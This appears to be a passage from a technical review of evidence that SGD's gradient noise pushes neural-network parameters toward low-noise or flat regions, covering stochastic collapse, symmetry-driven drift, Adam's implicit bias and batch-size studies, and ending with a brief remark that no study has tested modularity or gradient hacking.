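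SGD can even converge to a maximum of the average loss. In one example, the loss is w²/2 on half of the steps and −w² on the other half, so the average loss has a maximum at w = 0. At a learning rate of 0.8, each step multiplies w by 0.2 or 2.6. One step of each kind multiplies w by 0.52, so typical runs converge to the maximum, where there is no gradient noise, even though the mean of w across runs grows by 40% per step. Below a learning rate of 0.5, SGD escapes the maximum.

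These losses are artificial, but Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in a model closer to a neural network in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*. Their deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices and is trained on noisy labels to reproduce a fixed linear function. Doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged, so the network has infinitely many equally good solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp.

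Xu and colleagues assumed that, among the solutions with the lowest average loss, SGD selects those with the smallest mean squared batch gradient. They did not solve for SGD's motion. This "minimal-fluctuation" assumption comes from the finite-step penalty, not from Wentworth's term. In this model, though, Wentworth's formula points in the same direction as the penalty at every solution, because the label noise changes an example's gradient but not the trace of its Hessian, so Cov(g, tr h) is zero.

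They prove that all the selected solutions are equally sharp, wherever training starts. The network's depth, the inputs, the target function and the label noise determine how sharp they are. The selected solutions are the flattest available only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. Otherwise, SGD can reduce gradient noise by making the parameters affect the noisy outputs less, though this makes them affect the clean outputs more. Sharpness weights both kinds of output equally, so it can rise while gradient noise falls.

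The difference can be large. One of their experiments used a three-layer network with two outputs, with label noise of standard deviation 10 on one and 0.1 on the other. For these settings, the theorem gives a Hessian trace of about 258, compared with 12 for the flattest solution.

In simulations of the linear network, SGD moved to sharper solutions when label noise was uneven, and to the minimum sharpness the theorem predicts when it was equal. When Xu and colleagues switched from small batches to full-batch descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped. This confirms that batch noise caused the sharpening, but doesn't show which effect of the noise was responsible, because Wentworth's drift would also disappear without batch noise.

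Xu and colleagues then tested small nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer. These also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. The effect levelled off when the imbalance was extreme, which they attributed to limited training time. They suggest that ordinary language data could have the same effect, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs. This remains a conjecture, because their transformer tests used synthetic data with artificial label noise.

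## What experiments on neural networks show

A direct test of Wentworth's formula would start many copies of a network along a flat direction, measure the noise covariance Σ there, and check whether the copies move toward lower noise at the predicted rate. No published study seems to do all of this. Most experiments measure where training ends or some other effect of noise. The closest evidence comes from parts of parameter space where the network's structure determines how the noise varies.

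### Where gradient noise vanishes

In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), Chen, Kunin and colleagues studied regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. One such region contains networks with a dead neuron, whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. Most activation functions map zero to zero, so this neuron outputs zero. The gradient of each outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, and the gradients of the incoming weights depend on the outgoing weights. All these gradients are therefore zero on every example, so there is no gradient noise to make the neuron active again.

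Another region contains networks in which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. The two neurons get the same gradient from every example, so SGD can only move them together, and there is no noise in the difference between them.

Close to such a region the noise is weak, and it grows with distance, as in the toy model near θ = 0. For a single parameter, with the region at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues proved that SGD's continuous approximation is drawn in if

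L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where D = ηΣ/(2B), as before. The noise term is never negative, so in one dimension noise always helps the attraction. It can even hold SGD at a maximum of the loss, as in the earlier example. For the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has a maximum at θ = 0, noise of strength ζθ does this once ζ² exceeds 2μ.

This is a special case of Wentworth's effect. Near zero, his formula gives a drift of −D″(0)θ, and a typical run moves at half that speed, as the median does in the toy model. Chen and colleagues also credit an earlier paper by Jeff HaoChen and others with the conjecture that SGD noise favours parameters "where the noise covariance is smaller", which is nearly Wentworth's claim.

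Attraction is harder to guarantee with many parameters. Suppose the noise is equally strong in d directions leading away from the low-noise region, and its variance is proportional to the squared distance from that region. If the loss is flat, noise pulls typical runs inward when d = 1, leaves their typical distance unchanged when d = 2, and pushes them outward when d is 3 or more. Wentworth's drift points inward in every case, and the density of runs is highest near the region, but with more directions there is far more space farther out. Two neurons can differ in as many directions as each has weights, so whether noise draws them together depends on how unevenly it is spread among those directions.

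Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In many layers, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They counted the independent neurons in each layer, leaving out those with very small weights and counting each group of near-copies as one. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons.

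They also held the learning rate at 0.1 for different lengths of time before cutting it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet networks that stayed longer at the high rate ended with fewer independent neurons and better test accuracy. The parameters were still moving after the loss had stopped improving, which is consistent with a drift along flat directions.

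These experiments measured how similar the weights became rather than the drift. A higher learning rate strengthens the noise, but it also strengthens the finite-step effects that exist without noise. Varying the batch size gives a cleaner comparison, because smaller batches increase the noise without changing the learning rate. Those results were less supportive, because the number of independent neurons changed with batch size in complicated ways.

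Chen and colleagues used a two-layer linear network trained on noisy data to explain the better test accuracy. In this model, SGD never learns a pattern whose strength in the data is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate and the noise variance. Weak patterns are more likely to be accidents of the training set, so not learning them helps the network generalise. This gives some support to the hypothesis that opened Wentworth's post, that SGD is biased toward simpler models.

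### Motion along symmetry directions

Many networks have flat directions because of their structure. The rescaling that works for the matrices of a deep linear network also works for a single neuron with a linear or ReLU activation, if its bias is scaled along with its incoming weights. This rescaling leaves the loss unchanged on every example, not just on average. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient noise moves the parameters along such directions toward a particular point.

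The smallest example has two weights, u and w, and a loss that depends only on their product. Let r be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to uw. One SGD step changes u by −ηrw and w by −ηru, and so

u² − w² becomes (1 − η²r²)(u² − w²)

The difference u² − w² shrinks whether r is positive or negative. Suppose u = 3, w = 1, η = 0.1, and r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average step is zero, but each step reduces u² − w² by 1%, so it falls from 8 to about 2.9 after 100 steps. If the loss keeps the product uw near 3, both weights end up near √3. The total gradient variance, here u² + w², then falls from 10 to 6, the lowest value possible for that product.

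The same holds for the other symmetries of this kind. Without weight decay (an added penalty on large weights), the motion stops where total gradient variance is lowest along the symmetry direction. For linear networks, this supports the assumption by Xu and colleagues that SGD selects the solutions with the smallest gradient fluctuations.

The motion is also exactly the one that Wentworth's formula predicts. Let C be the quantity that noiseless descent would conserve, such as u² − w². Because no example has a gradient along ∇C, D∇C is zero everywhere, and so is its divergence. The product rule then gives

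tr(D∇²C) = −(∇·D)·∇C

Ziyin and colleagues calculated the left side, the rate at which noise changes C in the SDE. The right side is the rate at which Wentworth's drift would change C. There is no noise along ∇C, so random scatter does not hide the effect as it does along other flat directions.

The experiments by Ziyin and colleagues come closest to testing the drift in networks. On matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network, SGD converged to the predicted solutions, while full-batch descent from the same starting point ended more than ten times as far from them. They also trained a two-layer network with the nonlinear tanh activation function to reproduce 40 random inputs, with extra noise in one of the target outputs. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the internal representations of the two layers matched each other as the theory predicts, but after full-batch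 descent they did not. Networks with three other activation functions, including ReLU, behaved similarly.

These tests checked where the drift ends up more closely than how fast it gets there. They also used small networks, and tanh networks have the symmetry only approximately. More fundamentally, moving along an exact symmetry does not change what the network computes, so this part of the drift cannot by itself make a network generalise better.

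Gradient noise early in training can affect later training. In one small factorisation problem, SGD diverged when it started at a learning rate of 0.008. When Ziyin and colleagues started at 0.001 and raised the rate to 0.008 after 5,000 steps, training stayed stable because the noise had already moved the weights to a flatter point. For other data, the noise led to sharper solutions.

### Gradient variance and generalisation

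More recently, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) studied whether low gradient noise goes with better performance on new data. In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, they built an artificial problem with two parameters and 30 loss functions. All 30 have a minimum at (7, 7), and each also has a second minimum or a maximum somewhere else. Lan and colleagues made each training set by drawing 30 times from these functions at random with replacement. By chance, some training sets contain many functions with a minimum in the same wrong place.

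In one such set, the wrong minimum was deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), but gradients at the wrong minimum varied more between functions. SGD still settled at (7, 7), and it spent most of its time where the gradient variance was low. Across all the runs, SGD's average test loss was 5.3, compared with 11 or more for full-batch descent, with or without constant random noise. The constant-noise runs show that adding noise was not enough to match SGD's performance.

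Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Wentworth's picture of a pollen grain that lingers in cool water. But it doesn't isolate his drift, because noise can also carry a training run over a barrier, and Lan and colleagues attribute the result to the finite-step penalty on tr Σ. They also chose a starting point from which SGD generalised poorly, to show that the preference can fail.

In one experiment, a small neural network was trained to classify pictures of clothing, with an added penalty on the squared gradient of each batch. The penalty generally lowered the test loss, although strong penalties could raise it at high learning rates. This suggests that solutions with small batch gradients generalise better, a question Wentworth's post left open, but it doesn't show that ordinary SGD drifts to them.

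### When SGD chooses a valley

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when during training noise has its effect. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and, from various points in the run, continued training copies of it with full-batch descent, which has no gradient noise. Each copy slid to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. Copies that switched later ended up in flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a point they call freezing. Copies that switched after that point all misclassified nearly the same test images, which suggests that the original run had stopped moving between valleys.

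They repeated this 20 times for each of many learning rates and batch sizes. A higher ratio η/B delayed freezing, even after they allowed for the larger steps, and it led to flatter final solutions. Test accuracy varied little, because the task is easy.

Yang and colleagues measured flatness and the choice of valley, not motion toward low noise. In their explanation, noise is proportional to curvature, so flatter valleys also have less noise, and their results cannot separate a preference for flatness from a preference for low noise. In most settings, the choice of valley froze by the time the network first classified every training image correctly, so it happened while the loss slope was still large compared with the noise-gradient drift. After freezing, the drift could move parameters only within the chosen valley.

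### Adam

Most large models are trained with a version of Adam. Unlike SGD, Adam averages the gradient over recent steps and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Both quantities are computed from running averages, with decay rates β₁ and β₂, and higher values give older gradients more weight.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which should weaken Wentworth's drift. In the toy model, SGD's steps are ±ηθ, so they shrink as θ approaches zero. Adam divides the gradient, ±θ, by its typical size, |θ|. Once its running averages have adjusted, its steps are therefore about equally large everywhere, and the pull toward zero largely disappears.

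In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) calculated how batch noise changes Adam's average step when training shuffles the data. Two of their five noise terms contain derivatives of Σ, as Wentworth's formula does. They set both aside, one because its coefficient is small and the other because a heuristic argument suggests it favours neither sharp nor flat solutions. The terms they kept depend on the size of the noise relative to the gradient.

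These terms predict that, with β₁ = 0.9, raising β₂ should lead to flatter solutions when batches are small and sharper ones when batches are large, with the switch at a batch size of about 2 tr Σ/|∇L|². Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal in a small language model trained repeatedly on the same text, and in a Llama 3 model with 280 million parameters trained on about 25 billion tokens without repetition. Batch noise therefore affects where Adam ends up, but the analysis leaves little role for the kind of term Wentworth proposed.

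### Evidence that noise matters little

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD without batch noise. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD. They then changed full-batch training one stage at a time:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 75.42% |
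| Ten times as many passes, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the size of each gradient | 93.85% |
| Also penalising squared batch gradients, at twice the learning rate | 95.68% |

So most of the original gap came from too few steps and unstable training. The runs in the table still used random crops and flips. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these with a fixed set of altered images, full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

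Good generalisation on this task therefore doesn't require Wentworth's drift, which is zero without batch noise. But the last stage added the penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived, which includes tr Σ, so Geiping and colleagues removed the random steps but kept a push toward low gradient variance. Their result leaves open whether the drift provides some of that push in ordinary SGD.

The case for a useful noise bias is weaker for large language models, which usually see most of their data only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes on two image classifiers and the language model GPT-2-small. Noisier runs often ended with a lower test loss when training repeated a limited dataset, but less noise gave a lower loss at every step when the data were fresh or nearly so.

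Researchers proposed that noisy training on fresh data follows the same "golden path" as noiseless training, only less efficiently. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 32, then switched to batches of 512 after 1,500 steps to reduce the noise. Its loss quickly fell to the loss curve of a network trained with low noise. At equal loss, its predictions differed from those of a low-noise network by about as much as two low-noise networks' predictions differed from each other. GPT-2-small behaved similarly.

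This is good evidence that noise had little lasting effect on what these networks computed, but weaker evidence about its effect on their parameters. Vyas and colleagues compared losses and predictions, and note that the simplest version of their hypothesis fails for weights, partly because of dead neurons. Their measurements would miss any drift along a symmetry direction. Their supporting theorem also assumes equal noise everywhere, which makes Wentworth's drift zero by assumption. The same limit applies to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), which found that linear networks learn the same features in the same order with and without noise.

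Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, challenged the view that small batches are a handicap in single-pass training. They tuned four optimisers for a language model with 30 million parameters, and all four did best with the smallest batches when every run saw the same amount of text. This is compatible with the results of Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs after equal numbers of steps, because a smaller batch allows more steps on the same text. The advantage is therefore in efficiency and is not evidence that noise selects better solutions.

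Marek and colleagues suggest that language-model training stops far from any minimum. If so, the slope of the loss should usually outweigh the noise-gradient drift, except along directions that are nearly flat throughout. Marek and colleagues also found that SGD without momentum trains language models competitively when batches are small, and *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports a similar result for SGD with momentum on models the size of GPT-2. Researchers could therefore test Wentworth's formula on a language model trained with small batches, where the drift should be strongest, and without the complications of Adam.

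### Modularity and gradient hacking

None of these studies tested Wentworth's conjecture that the drift favours modular networks. The work on stochastic collapse comes closest, but removing neurons or making them duplicates of one another makes a network effectively smaller without dividing it into separate parts.

In 2022, Wentworth mentored a project on modularity that tried to replicate an experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon. They had evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. When the way the task combined the two sides kept changing, the networks developed a separate module for each side. The replication mostly failed. This weakens the biological analogy that motivated Wentworth, but both experiments used evolutionary algorithms, which mutate networks and keep the best ones instead of following gradients, so the failure is not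 evidence about SGD noise.

Nor did any of the studies test adamShimi's suggestion that SGD might favour gradient hacking.
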